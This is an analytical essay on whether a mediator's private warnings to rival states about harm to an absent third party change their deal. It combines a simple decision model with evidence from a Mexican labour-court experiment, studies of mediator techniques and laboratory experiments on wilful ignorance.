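# Whether privately warning rival states about third-party costs changes their negotiated deals

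## What a private warning is and how it could change a deal

A negotiated agreement that suits two rival states can harm people who take no part in the talks. In an invented case, rivals A and B are close to settling a border that runs along a river. One clause lets each raise embankments on its own bank to protect farmland that both have wanted to develop for years. In a wet spring, the embankments will push floodwater downstream into a third country, C, which has no delegate at the talks. A mediator's engineers work out how much of C will flood, and the mediator tells only A and B. The two states then decide what to do with the clause.

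Whether that conversation changes the deal depends on what A and B believed beforehand, how much they care about C, and whether anyone could later find out that they knew.

C is the third party, meaning a state, group or person that an agreement affects but that nobody represents in the talks. (Much writing on mediation uses the same phrase for the mediator.) The flooding is a third-party cost. A private warning is a statement about such a cost, made in confidence to the negotiating states and not published. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School calls deals like this one "parasitic value creation". As the Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking* explains, he means that negotiators look so hard for benefits to those at the table that they overlook the harm to everybody else. He accepts that a deal may hurt some outsiders, so long as it adds value for society overall.

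### What a mediator may say

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which an outsider helps two or more parties, with their consent, to prevent, manage or resolve a conflict by developing agreements they all accept. The mediator cannot impose a settlement. Some mediators, such as a great power that can offer or withhold aid, have leverage, which is the ability to reward or punish a party for what it decides, but a mediator who only warns does not use leverage.

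Mediators differ in how much of their own opinion they offer. A facilitating mediator runs the conversation, asks questions and carries proposals between the parties. An evaluating mediator also gives evaluative feedback, meaning a personal judgement of a party's case or a proposed deal. The distinction comes from a grid that the law professor Leonard Riskin published in the 1990s, but it is not clear-cut. Lande (2021), in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, argues that the two labels rest on false assumptions and mislead the mediators who use them. Riskin later wrote that most mediators probably do both, often within the same part of a conversation.

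Mediators of either style can use reality-testing, which means using questions or evidence to make a party check its beliefs about what a choice will bring. *Informed Decision-making in Judicial Mediation and the Assessment of Litigation Risk* (Keet, 2018) describes several ways a mediating judge can do this. Most bluntly, she tells the parties how she would rule if she had to decide today. More gently, she says that many judges would have doubts about a certain point, or just asks the parties what they expect to happen at trial. Depending on her tone, even a question can convey her opinion. In the river talks, the mediator could ask A what a wet spring would do to C, show a flood map, or say outright that the clause will flood two valleys. Any of these could count as a private warning if it conveys the size of the harm.

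Reality-testing is ordinarily about the party's own prospects, though. A litigant learns that she may lose, or that winning will cost more than it brings in. Keet does list effects on third parties among the things a client should consider before trial, but as a cost of litigation to weigh against the client's expected award. A warning about C informs A of somebody else's loss. The evidence on evaluation in court disputes is therefore useful, but it concerns people who learn about their own prospects.

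People have long disagreed about whether mediators should raise harm to outsiders at all. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, examined three American disputes that mediators had settled, over a dam on the Snoqualmie River in Washington State, a switch from oil to coal at the Brayton Point power station in Massachusetts, and the Foothills water project near Denver. None of the mediators seemed much concerned about groups outside the talks. Yet the Brayton Point agreement risked worsening acid rain across the Northeast, and the Foothills agreement could one day leave Denver residents badly short of water. Susskind concluded that environmental mediators should concern themselves with unrepresented groups and with the long-term and spillover effects of the settlements they help reach.

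Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that this would turn the mediator into something other than a mediator. In his account, the mediator is an "agent of reality" who tells a party candidly, often in a private meeting called a caucus, that it will not get what it is asking for, but not that the demand is wrong. The mediator also presses the parties to think about absent groups, but only those that could block the agreement afterwards. He cannot speak for the other absent groups because he does not know who they are, what they would have said or what they care about most.

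C cannot block anything, so a mediator of Stulberg's kind might well keep quiet about the flood. Stulberg's objection is strongest against a mediator who steers the talks toward an outcome he has chosen. A mediator who gives a private warning does less than that, because he reports a harm and leaves the decision to the negotiating states. The point about absent parties still stands, since an engineer can estimate how deep the water would be in C but not which valley C would rather lose.

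The United Nations guidance is compatible with warnings of this sort. Under the guidance, mediators should be impartial, which is distinct from being neutral, because a UN mediator usually has a mandate to uphold certain principles and may have to explain them to the parties. Mediators should also criticise the parties in public as little as possible and keep up frank exchanges in private. If the emerging settlement conflicts with international law, the mediator may suspend the effort or withdraw. Withdrawal is hard to keep private, since other governments will want to know why the mediator left.

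### One state's decision

Take A alone for the moment, and suppose it must either keep the clause or drop it. A keeps the clause if

g > w·c + p·R

A's gain from the clause is g, and the harm A believes it would do to C is c. The weight w measures how much A cares about outsiders: at 0 it does not care, and at 1 a loss to C counts as much as a loss of its own. The chance that A's prior knowledge becomes public is p, and R is the penalty if it does. Gains, harms and penalties are in the same invented units. "A" is shorthand for the handful of officials who decide, and w stands for whatever mix of conscience and domestic politics makes them take C into account.

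R is the extra penalty A faces for having known about the flood beforehand. C will notice the flood and blame A for it in any case, so A can subtract the penalty for the flood itself from g at the start. Part of R is an audience cost, the penalty voters, elites or allies impose on a leader when they learn of conduct they disapprove of. Part is a reputational cost, the loss a state suffers when others trust it less or think worse of it. Knowledge can also have legal effects, which may help or hurt A.

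Suppose A gains 10 from the clause. Before the warning, A thinks the harm to C is about 5, and it has no special knowledge that anyone could expose. The warning raises A's estimate of the harm, c, to 30.

| Situation | w | c | p | R | w·c + p·R | Clause, with g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | – | 0.5 | survives |
| Warning, no risk of exposure, A cares little | 0.1 | 30 | 0 | – | 3 | survives |
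| Warning, no risk of exposure, A cares more | 0.4 | 30 | 0 | – | 12 | falls |
| Warning, A cares little, a leak is fairly likely | 0.1 | 30 | 0.2 | 40 | 3 + 8 = 11 | falls |
| Warning, A cares little, a leak is unlikely | 0.1 | 30 | 0.05 | 40 | 3 + 2 = 5 | survives |

With no risk of exposure, A has to weigh C's losses at least a third as heavily as its own before the warning changes anything. If w stays at 0.1, the chance of exposure has to exceed 17.5 per cent. In the fourth row, neither concern for C (3) nor fear of exposure (8) would have been enough alone, so a later explanation that credits either one for the state giving way will be only partly right.

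A warning can change c, p or R. It raises c only if the information is new to A and A believes it. If A's own engineers had already arrived at 30, the warning leaves c unchanged. Mediators also vary a good deal in credibility. If A puts the harm at 17.5, halfway between its old guess and the mediator's figure, even the more caring version of A keeps the clause, since 0.4 × 17.5 is only 7. The warning can raise p even when A already knew everything, because the mediator, the mediator's staff and B can now all testify that somebody told A. It can also raise R, because A looks a good deal worse if it was told on 3 March, with a map, than if it only might have guessed.

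Economists have used similar rules to describe individuals. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) models people as valuing a moral payoff as well as wealth. The moral payoff from an act falls as the harm to others, the strength of the social norm against the act and the amount of scrutiny increase. These factors can reinforce one another, since breaking a norm hurts more when people are watching, so adding w·c to p·R is a simplification.

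The nearest formal model is that of Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2026), in *Moral Narratives and Social Norms*. A person chooses whether to do something that costs her c and benefits others by e. She cares about others to degree v, and she also cares, with strength µ, about how moral she looks. A person of the more caring type does the decent thing if

v·e − c + µ·(gain in image) > 0

Apart from the image term, this is the rule above with c in place of g, e in place of c, and v in place of w. The image term depends on what observers infer about a person's character from what she did, so the stigma of a selfish act depends on how they expected a decent person to behave. If everyone expects even well-meaning states to push flood water onto their neighbours, observers learn little about A when it does so, and R is small. The model also contains a less caring type who never does the decent thing,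 however great the harm and however much image is at stake, so a warning would not change what a state of that type does.

In this model, arguments that stress the harm raise both the direct and the reputational stakes. The reputational stakes rise only if an audience has also heard the argument, so a private warning raises only the direct stakes unless A thinks it may leak.

The main predictions have some experimental support. Bénabou and colleagues report that Hillenbrand and Verrina tested them in 2022 with donations to charity. Arguments for giving increased donations, especially among selfish people, and made those who gave nothing look worse. Arguments against giving protected the image of people who gave nothing but did not reduce total donations. Donating to charity in an experiment is very different from negotiating a border treaty, however. Levitt and List warn that people in a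 laboratory know they are being watched and recorded, which exaggerates generous behaviour. They also expect self-interest to weigh more as the stakes rise, though not always. Secret talks between governments combine high stakes with little scrutiny, so values of w from the laboratory are probably too high for states, if they apply at all.

So far A could only accept or reject the clause. Real negotiators can also amend it, so a warning may work even on a state that cares very little about the harm. In the earlier example with w = 0.1 and no risk of exposure, A kept the clause. Suppose a holding basin would remove 25 of the 30 units of harm and reduce A's gain from 10 units to 8. A is left with 10 − 3 = 7 under the original clause and 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 with the basin, so it builds the basin. Before the warning, A thought the total harm was 5, which it weighed at only 0.5, so it would not have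 given up 2 units of gain to prevent it. A mediator who proposes such a fix along with the warning therefore needs much less goodwill from A than one who only delivers the warning.

### What the rival can pay

Whether the clause stays in the deal also depends on B. Suppose A is in the position of the fourth row, gaining 10 from the clause but feeling a cost of 11. A would drop the clause on its own, since keeping it leaves A worse off by 1. Suppose B also gains 10 but feels a cost of only 5, perhaps because it expects less trouble if the story comes out. B is better off by 5 with the clause, so it can offer A a side payment, which is something one negotiating party gives the other to keep it in the deal. Any side payment worth between 1 and 5 leaves both of them better off than they would be without the clause. Between rivals it need not be money; it could be a fishing concession or a few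 kilometres of hillside.

If side payments are easy, the clause can survive even when A's felt cost exceeds its own gain, as long as the two states' combined gains exceed their combined felt costs. Here the gains total 20 and the felt costs total 16. If the warning had raised B's felt cost to 11 as well, the costs would total 22, and no payment could save the clause. This gives the mediator a reason to warn both states, since an unwarned state may pay the warned one to keep the clause. Warning both also gives each rival proof of what the other knew. Either could publish that proof if relations worsened, but it would also reveal that it had been warned itself.

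Side payments between rivals are often hard to arrange. Each side may doubt that the other will deliver, and a visible payment for an unpopular clause is evidence that someone had misgivings about it.

C could in principle pay A and B to drop the clause. It is worth only 4 to them jointly, after their felt costs, and it costs C 30 if the mediator's figure is right, so C would be willing to pay more than 4 to remove it. (The deal also fails Bazerman's test, since it brings the two states 20 and takes 30 from their neighbour.) But C cannot make an offer about a clause it has never heard of, and a private warning does not inform C. Keeping C uninformed has some merit, because if C paid, A and B would learn that threatening to flood people is profitable.

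### Two kinds of cover

Suppose the clause stays in the deal and the water comes. A then has to explain itself, and a private warning affects two different things A might say.

A can say that it did not know about the costs to third parties, and it has deniability if nobody can disprove this. A private warning makes the claim false, but nobody can disprove it as long as the warning stays secret. A careful government might try to avoid the risk of exposure by declining the briefing. This is wilful ignorance, which means choosing not to learn easily available facts about how one's choice affects others. The government then avoids lying, although news that it refused the briefing can also leak.

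Alternatively, A can say that it knew about the harm, looked into it properly and judged it acceptable. The warning helps A make this case, because A can point to the meeting, the map and the questions its ministers asked. Denial works only while no record comes to light, so a state may well deny that it knew until the record leaks, then produce the file to show that it considered the harm. If the file halves the penalty in the fourth row, from 40 to 20, A's total felt cost falls from 11 to 7 and the clause stays in the deal after all. A mediator who documents a warning carefully may raise p and lower R at the same time.

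How well each claim works depends on the audience. In the model of Bénabou and colleagues, someone who acts selfishly can plead ignorance if people generally expect self-interest, though having an excuse is better. Where people expect decent behaviour, silence does not help, and only a good enough excuse avoids the damage. Audiences also have reason to wonder whether anyone who offers an excuse examined her responsibilities honestly or was looking for a way out. A long record of consultations raises the same doubt about A.

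Outsiders may also blame A less because the harm is indirect. The Program on Negotiation describes an experiment that Bazerman and three colleagues modelled on a real case, in which the drug company Merck sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm that then raised the prices at least tenfold. Participants forgave a price rise that followed such a sale more readily than a smaller one that the original owner imposed directly. A separate group compared the two side by side and did see the indirect rise as an ethical problem. A only builds embankments on its own land, and the river then carries the harm elsewhere. Outsiders may not be very angry about that until someone points out that it is no better than opening a sluice.

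### The missing experiment

In a direct test, researchers would give many pairs of negotiators a deal with a clause that harms someone absent from the talks, have a mediator privately warn half of the pairs, and compare how often the two groups keep the clause. They would also vary the chance of a leak. No published study appears to have done this, and nobody can assign real border treaties at random. The existing evidence covers only parts of the problem.

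Court disputes show what litigants do after a neutral person tells them something unwelcome, though the information is about their own case rather than costs to third parties. Laboratory bargains that affect a powerless third person can isolate w, because the experimenter can state the harm exactly and keep the choices anonymous. Research on international crises bears on whether governments believe mediators, and therefore on whether a warning changes c at all.

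Diplomatic history provides cases with real states but no control group. The 1975 Algiers Agreement between Iran and Iraq can stand in for the flood deal, with the Kurds in the place of C. Japan, an outsider to a missile deal between the United States and the Soviet Union, delivered its own warning in 1986 and 1987, and delivered it to an ally. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is something like a standing source of warnings, since it advises governments on the harm their policies do to other countries. That advice can be compared with the purchase deals between the United States and China, which are bargains between rivals. The campaign to free twenty women prisoners allows a comparison of private with public pressure, although the women were not in prison because of a deal between two rivals. The closest material on R and the two kinds of cover is the Red Cross reports on Iraq and the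 Srebrenica judgment, which concern the consequences a state later faces for what it knew. Experiments with AI mediators may be the cheapest way to run a controlled test, since a researcher can repeat a warning word for word in hundreds of negotiations.

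## Feedback from neutrals in court disputes: the Mexico City labour court and other studies

Courts are one of the few places where researchers have randomly chosen which real negotiators receive information and then checked what they agreed to. The strongest evidence comes from Mexico City's labour court, where a neutral outsider showed workers and employers how cases like theirs usually end. Other studies, mostly American, look at what happens when people question their own case or when a mediator gives an opinion, and their results are mixed.

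### A prediction on a sheet of paper

Mexican employers owe most workers they dismiss at least 90 days' wages, and workers who do not receive the money can sue. The Mexico City court receives more than 35,000 cases a year and finishes fewer than 30,000. One reason for the backlog may be that both sides expect to win. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, asked people at hearings how likely they were to win. In the first group of cases, the average estimate was 79 per cent from the workers' side and 68 per cent from the employers' lawyers, which cannot both be right. A statistical model estimated the workers' chance at 41 per cent. Only 27 per cent of the workers knew that the basic entitlement was 90 days' pay.

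The researchers built the model from 2,158 of the court's old files at first and 5,005 later. It used facts from a worker's initial claim, such as her wage, hours and length of service, to estimate how likely each outcome was and how much money she would collect. On one specimen sheet, the law entitles the worker to about 44,100 pesos if she wins, but the average for similar cases is about 18,700. About a quarter of the workers in those cases dropped them and got nothing, and those who settled received about 26,000.

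A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining the sheet, said that the figures were averages from past cases, and gave no legal advice. The parties could then negotiate with help from one of the court's conciliators.

Sadka and colleagues ran the experiment three times:

- In spring 2016 they took 636 cases at any stage in one section of the court, and chose at random which ones would get a prediction.
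- The following winter they took 1,096 cases at their first hearing, in five sections, and randomised by day.
- In 2017 and 2018 they took 1,929 dismissed workers who had come to the court for information and had not yet hired a lawyer, again randomising by day.

In spring 2016, about 11 per cent of the cases that received a prediction settled on the day of the hearing, compared with 6 per cent of those that did not. At first hearings the figures were about 20 and 16 per cent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance, even by a lenient standard. Among workers without a lawyer, 39 per cent of those who received no prediction settled within two months, and receiving one raised that share by about 6 percentage points.

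Unlike the earlier sheets, those for the first hearings gave each side different information. The court's conciliators had suggested giving each side an expected settlement and a reason to worry about refusing it, so workers saw how often people like them collected nothing, and employers saw how much the winners collected on average. A mediator who chooses which true facts to show each side does something similar. Tailoring the sheets made no obvious difference here, since the effect was about as large as it had been with identical sheets.

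To test whether the attention alone made people settle, the researchers handed out a leaflet that urged people to use the conciliators but contained nothing about their own case. The leaflet had no effect on settlement. The parties also did not simply adopt the predicted amount. Only 29 per cent of settlements in the prediction group came within a quarter of it, compared with 24 per cent in the other group.

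The prediction did not change workers' beliefs much either. Those without a lawyer initially put their chance of winning at 89 per cent, and lowered it by an average of 6 points after seeing the sheet. Only 30 per cent of them lowered their estimate at all. Most people who receive good evidence from a neutral source apparently keep most of their earlier beliefs, although a small average change was enough to produce some extra settlements.

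Those settlements seem to have been good for the workers. About three and a half years after the hearings, 48 per cent of the cases with a prediction had settled, compared with 41 per cent of those without. Rulings that left the worker with nothing were less common, at 20 per cent compared with 27 per cent, so many of the workers who settled because of the prediction would probably have lost otherwise.

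### The worker had to be in the room

Lawyers for both sides were at nearly every hearing, but the worker came to only 18 per cent of them. Sadka and colleagues pooled the first two experiments to compare hearings with and without the worker present. The effects in the table are in percentage points.

| Worker at the hearing? | Settled that day, no prediction | Effect of prediction | Settled within about 42 months, no prediction | Effect of prediction |
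|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 11% | +2 | 44% | −2 |
| Yes | 23% | +15 | 50% | +9 |

When the worker was present, the prediction had a large effect on settlements that day. The estimated long-run effect of 9 points is less certain, because by the usual standards it could be due to chance. When the worker was absent, the prediction made no detectable difference, even though her lawyer had usually received the same sheet and explanation. Settlements did not rise later either, as they should have if lawyers had told their clients about the prediction.

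The researchers did not decide who attended, so workers who came may have been unusually ready to settle, though some evidence suggests otherwise. The court assigns hearing times at random, and workers are more likely to attend the earliest and latest slots. Sadka and colleagues used this to correct for who chose to come, and the result hardly changed. Among cases without a prediction, those where the worker had attended were also not significantly more likely to have settled by the end.

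The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers. The public-lawyer group had just 132 cases, so the lack of an effect there is weak evidence. Private lawyers typically charge about 2,000 pesos to file a case and then take 30 per cent of whatever the worker recovers. That share only partly aligns the lawyer's interests with the client's, because the typical lawyer in the survey had more than 30 open cases and could absorb the loss of some of them, while the worker has only one case and has just lost her job.

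Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employer offers 15,000 pesos today and the alternative is a 40 per cent chance of 50,000 in two years. The lawyer's 30 per cent share is 4,500 now or an average of 6,000 later. If money loses 10 per cent of its value to him for each year of delay, the later sum is worth about 5,000 today, so he would rather wait. The worker's share is 10,500 now or an average of 14,000 later. The median worker in the survey needed about 50 per cent more money to wait a year, so the 14,000 would be worth about 6,200 to her today. She should take the offer, but her lawyer gains from waiting, so he has a reason not to show her the sheet that would convince her to settle.

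Nobody observed the conversations between lawyers and clients, so this explanation is an inference from the settlement records. Lawyers may also have forgotten what the numbers meant, though Sadka and colleagues think that unlikely with such a simple sheet. Whatever the reason, informing lawyers did not have the same effect as informing their clients.

Agents can also distort messages going the other way. Colorado Lawyer's *The Benefits of Promoting Party Self-Determination in Mediation* (2022) describes a three-way dispute in which one lawyer told the other parties that his client had no changes to a draft settlement. The draft was missing a term the client cared about, and the client refused to sign. The other two parties went to court to enforce the draft, and the case went to appeal.

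In the river talks, the mediator would normally speak to delegations, which act as agents for their governments. State A's chief negotiator may have spent two years on the treaty and may expect a promotion when it is signed. If the mediator shows her the flood map, she can leave it out of her report or mention it only deep in the text. The minister who could drop the clause then decides as though nobody had given a warning. He might even prefer this, because he can later say truthfully that he never saw the map.

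So who hears a warning may matter more than how well the mediator words it. A mediator could ask to brief the minister in person, or ask the delegation to bring back a reply from him, but either step would make a leak more likely. The Mexican results are still somewhat encouraging. Employers themselves came to only 1.4 per cent of hearings, so most of the extra settlements must have been reached with just one of the two principals in the room.

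### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried something closer to reality-testing, with no outside prediction. They paired 98 American business students as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence. They knew that a judge had read it too and had set an award that would apply if they failed to agree, but they did not know that the award was $30,560. They had 30 minutes to bargain, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in pretend legal fees. The results counted towards their course grades.

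Before bargaining, half of the pairs read a short note warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's decision. The note also asked readers to write down the weaknesses in their own case.

| | Ordinary pairs (26) | Pairs who listed weaknesses (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
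| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

That is nine failed pairs compared with one. The experiment was small, but the effect was large. The gap between the two sides' predictions also shrank, as would be expected if the exercise worked by making people more realistic.

In earlier work, the same researchers told people about the bias without asking them for a list. This changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. People expected their opponent to show the bias but thought they were immune. If a mediator remarks that negotiators tend to forget about outsiders, A may likewise agree that B does this but think that A itself does not. Asking A's officials to write down what the embankments would do to C, valley by valley, seems more promising, although nobody has tested it.

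Babcock and colleagues point out that their bargainers had no agents and no reputation to protect in future cases. Students in a negotiation class may also have guessed the purpose of the exercise. Most importantly for the comparison with a warning, a student who ignored a weakness could lose by doing so, because the judge might not ignore it.

### When mediators give opinions or apply pressure

The evidence from ordinary mediators is less impressive. In *Civil Case Mediations*, Wall and Chan-Serafin (2009) studied 62 American civil cases in which an observer followed the mediator through every stage and wrote down what everyone said. More than half of the cases settled, but the researchers detected no effect of the mediators' behaviour on whether a case settled.

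They went back to the transcripts to see why. They concluded that the mediator had made no difference to the agreement in 27 of the 62 cases. Ten of these had stalled at once, for instance because the plaintiff refused to concede anything, and in the other 17 the two sides were heading for a deal anyway. In the remaining 35 cases the mediators influenced the parties, but sometimes they were reacting to the parties instead. A very high opening demand from the plaintiff both led the mediator to apply a lot of pressure and often prevented a settlement.

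It is unclear how strong this evidence is. In a reply published with the article, the trial consultant Jeri Kagel complained that it did not define terms such as "aggressive tactics". Deciding from a transcript that the mediator made no difference also takes a good deal of judgement. The same researchers later found that settlement rates did vary with mediators' styles. Mediators who analysed both sides' cases evenly got more settlements than those who pushed hard, who in turn got more than those who stayed neutral.

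Some studies suggest that a mediator's opinions can do harm later. For the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), observers sat in on 116 small cases, many about debts or rent, and categorized what the mediators said. Mediators who offered more of their own opinions and solutions got neither more nor fewer agreements, but several months later their clients were less satisfied with the outcome, less likely to say it was working and less likely to recommend mediation. Mediators who drew solutions out of the parties got more agreements, and fewer of their cases came back to court for enforcement within a year.

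These results call for caution because the researchers did not assign mediators' techniques at random and reached only 114 of the 269 participants for the later interviews. The category for opinions also included telling a personal anecdote, praising both parties and finishing somebody's sentence, none of which is evaluative feedback in the sense used here. Part of the advantage of drawing out solutions comes from how the observers counted it. They included summing up what the parties had agreed and handing them the written agreement, which a mediator can generally do only after the parties agree.

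A separate Maryland study of child custody mediation linked "directing" behaviour by mediators to more hostile court filings afterwards. This behaviour included taking one parent's side, criticising a parent and telling people how to behave. According to Colorado Lawyer, the study showed that evaluation by mediators leads to more hostile filings. That seems too strong, because the researchers left the item for using an evaluative style out of their measure of directing when they analysed later filings. The study is better evidence against mediators who tell parents what to do than against those who give them information.

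*Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) describes 47 studies that an American Bar Association task force collected to find out which techniques work. The task force concluded that none of them works consistently. For most combinations of technique and outcome, at least as many studies found no effect as found one. Offering evaluations or recommendations generally either increased settlement or made no difference to it, and had mixed effects on how the parties felt about the mediation and each other. Pressuring the parties increased settlement in some studies but reduced it in others, and tended to leave them with a worse opinion of the mediator and the outcome. Asking the parties for their own solutions looked best, and no study found that it had harmful effects.

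Wissler's findings on caucuses matter here because a private warning normally takes place in one. Private meetings before mediation helped when the mediator used them to build trust, but had no effect or made settlement less likely when the mediator used them to get a party to accept a proposal. During mediation, caucuses increased settlement only in disputes between unions and employers. In the Maryland district court, people who spent more of the session in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator had pressured them and controlled the outcome. So it would be risky for a mediator to make a flood warning the subject of the first private meeting with A.

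A recent laboratory experiment on conciliation isolated the effect of having a neutral person make suggestions. Two participants bargained over how to share a loss, and if they failed to agree, a split drawn at random took effect. In some sessions, another participant, the conciliator, could suggest a non-binding split. On average, having a conciliator did not change how often the bargainers agreed or on what terms, but they reached agreement faster and with fewer offers. When both bargainers had shared money selfishly in a separate task, having a conciliator led to more equal agreements.

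This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to influence selfish negotiators. However, the person who benefited from a more equal split was part of the negotiation and could have refused a worse one, whereas C cannot refuse any deal.

### Why the results conflict

The most important difference among these studies is whether researchers assigned feedback at random or mediators chose when to give it. Mediators save their frankest opinions for difficult cases, and this alone can make useful feedback look harmful.

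Feedback can appear to reduce settlement even when it helps, if mediators give it mostly in hard cases. In an invented set of 200 disputes, 100 are easy and settle 70 per cent of the time without feedback, and 100 are hard and settle 30 per cent of the time without it. Feedback raises the chance of settlement by 10 percentage points in every case, and the mediators give it in 80 of the hard cases and 20 of the easy ones. Of the 100 cases with feedback, 48 settle (32 hard and 16 easy). Of the 100 without it, 62 settle (6 hard and 56 easy). An observer comparing the two groups would conclude that feedback lowers the settlement rate by 14 percentage points.

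Researchers can adjust for a case's difficulty if they can measure it, and the Maryland team tried to. But a plaintiff's stubbornness is hard to measure before the mediator has met him. Wissler notes that one team that found fewer settlements under pressure thought the disputants' stubbornness had caused both the pressure and the fewer settlements. The Mexican researchers avoided this problem by choosing at random which cases got a prediction.

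The studies also differ in what the parties received. The Mexican workers got a figure and a short explanation, without advice. Many of the American parties got a mix of analysis, recommendations and pressure from someone who wanted a settlement. Melissa Gomez, another trial consultant who replied to Wall and Chan-Serafin, has found that people subjected to aggressive techniques may decide that the mediator is biased and stop listening. A state that hears about C's valleys from a mediator who has pressured it all week may react the same way.

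The parties' prior knowledge probably also matters. Most of the Mexican workers did not know their basic legal entitlement, and they overestimated their chances by a factor of about two. An American company with an insurer and a law firm has usually worked out what a case is worth before mediation starts.

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. A mediator's opinion can leave the settlement rate unchanged and still make people unhappier with the result four months later. Small studies can also miss real effects. The conciliation experiment had a good chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point change in how often bargaining failed, but the Mexican predictions raised same-day settlement by only 4 or 5 points across all cases. The laboratory experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

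Together, these studies support the fairly narrow claim that specific, credible information about a person's own prospects can change what she agrees to, provided it reaches her, she did not already have it, and nobody is pressuring her at the same time.

### Whose losses the feedback is about

All of this feedback, like reality-testing in general, was about the parties' own prospects. A Mexican worker could act on the sheet without caring about her employer, the court's backlog or anyone else.

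Unless A fears a leak, news of harm to C affects A's decision only to the extent that A cares about outsiders, which is the weight w in its decision rule. Court studies do not measure w, so the 15-point effect among workers who heard their own odds cannot be used to estimate how often A would drop the clause.

Better information about their own prospects does not make people fairer, either. In the conciliation experiment, some bargainers knew in advance which split would take effect if they failed to agree, and they used this knowledge to seek a better deal for themselves. Equal splits were 14 percentage points less common when one of the two bargainers knew this, and 24 points less common when both did.

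The warning also has a different purpose from the prediction in the Mexican court. The prediction helped remove an obstacle to a deal between workers and employers, whereas the mediator wants A and B to give up part of a deal they already like. Nearly all of the court research counts more agreement as success, so it provides little evidence about persuading two satisfied parties to change their deal.

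In the 47 studies, the closest equivalent to a third party is the child in a custody dispute, who is greatly affected by the agreement but usually takes no part in the mediation. In the Maryland custody study, researchers found no link between how much the mediator directed the parents and whether the parents thought the agreement met their children's needs. But the researchers asked only the parents, who care far more about their children than A cares about C.

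A mediator can avoid part of this difficulty by talking about A's own interests. If C is likely to respond to the flood by closing its port to A's grain, the mediator can warn A of that, and then the court evidence does apply. This works only when C has some way to retaliate.

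## Laboratory bargains that affect a powerless third person

Economists have measured something close to w, the weight A gives to C's losses, by letting people divide money in ways that hurt somebody who has no say. One person decides alone in the simplest experiments, while in others two people have to agree, as A and B do.

### People who would rather not know

Much of this work goes back to a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One student, the decider, picks one of two options, and her choice settles what she and an anonymous recipient earn. They play once and never learn who the other was. The game has two versions:

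| | Decider earns | Recipient earns (conflict version) | Recipient earns (harmless version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 option | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| $5 option | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the basic experiment, all the deciders knew they were playing the conflict version, in which taking $6 instead of $5 gains the decider one dollar and costs the recipient four. Of these deciders, 74 per cent gave up the dollar. With no chance of exposure, people give it up if w, the weight they put on the recipient's payoff, is above 0.25.

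In the next experiment, a coin toss picked the version, and deciders were not told which. They could find out for free by clicking a button. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) recounts that 44 per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those took the $6. When the coin had picked the conflict version, 37 per cent of deciders chose the $5 option, half the earlier share.

This behavior is inconsistent with a fixed concern for others. A person who would give up a dollar to save a stranger four should always click, because clicking is free and reveals that opportunity half the time. So w seems to depend partly on whether a person has an excuse. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who chose fairly mainly dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann, more charitably, thinks some people believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know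 a selfish choice will cause harm.

The two explanations have different implications for a mediator when the forecast is uncertain. A warning that two valleys *will* flood removes the excuse under either explanation. If the engineers can say only that the valleys may flood, some of A's officials might keep the clause with a clear conscience.

People may also have skipped the button because clicking it took a small effort. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (a comment that borrows the original paper's title), replaced the button with two folders, one revealing the recipient's earnings and the other hiding them. Both were equally easy to open, and not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. The result held up in the conflict version, where 78 per cent chose fairly when they had the facts, compared with 22 per cent when they could avoid them. About half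 of those with a choice opened the folder that hid the facts. The experiment had only 54 students, half of them recipients.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) has since pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variants of this game. Forty per cent of people avoided facts they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the facts than when the experimenter supplied them. Those who avoided the facts on purpose were wilfully ignorant in the sense defined earlier.

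### Telling somebody who did not ask

The 15.6 points are a rough estimate of what a mediator gains by telling A outright about the harm instead of offering A a report it can leave unread. The experiments do not show how a warning compares with no information, because everyone in them already knew that their choice might hurt somebody.

Linh Vu's summary of the research for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, gives enough detail to work out whose behaviour the facts changed. When the experimenter told people the consequences, 55 per cent chose altruistically. When people could decide whether to know, 39 per cent did. Those who chose to find out, and learned that there was a conflict, were 7 points more altruistic than people who were simply told, which puts them at about 62 per cent. If these people would have behaved the same way had somebody just told them, the rest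 follows by subtraction:

| | Share of people | Altruistic when free to avoid the facts | Altruistic when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would look | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| Would not look | 40% | about 5% | about 45% |
| Everyone | 100% | 39% | 55% |

These are averages over many different experiments, so the two "about" figures are approximate. But they show that the whole effect comes from people who would have preferred not to know. Of every 100 such people, roughly 40 choose differently because they are told, and roughly 55 choose selfishly anyway.

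The table also shows why it would be a mistake to judge warnings by comparing governments that asked for information with those that did not. People who looked were 57 points more altruistic than people who did not, but most of that gap arose because more altruistic people were more likely to look. Supplying the facts to everybody raised altruism by only 16 points. Similarly, a government that commissions a study of downstream flooding probably cares more about its neighbours than one that doesn't, and it might have treated C better even if it had been given the study without asking.

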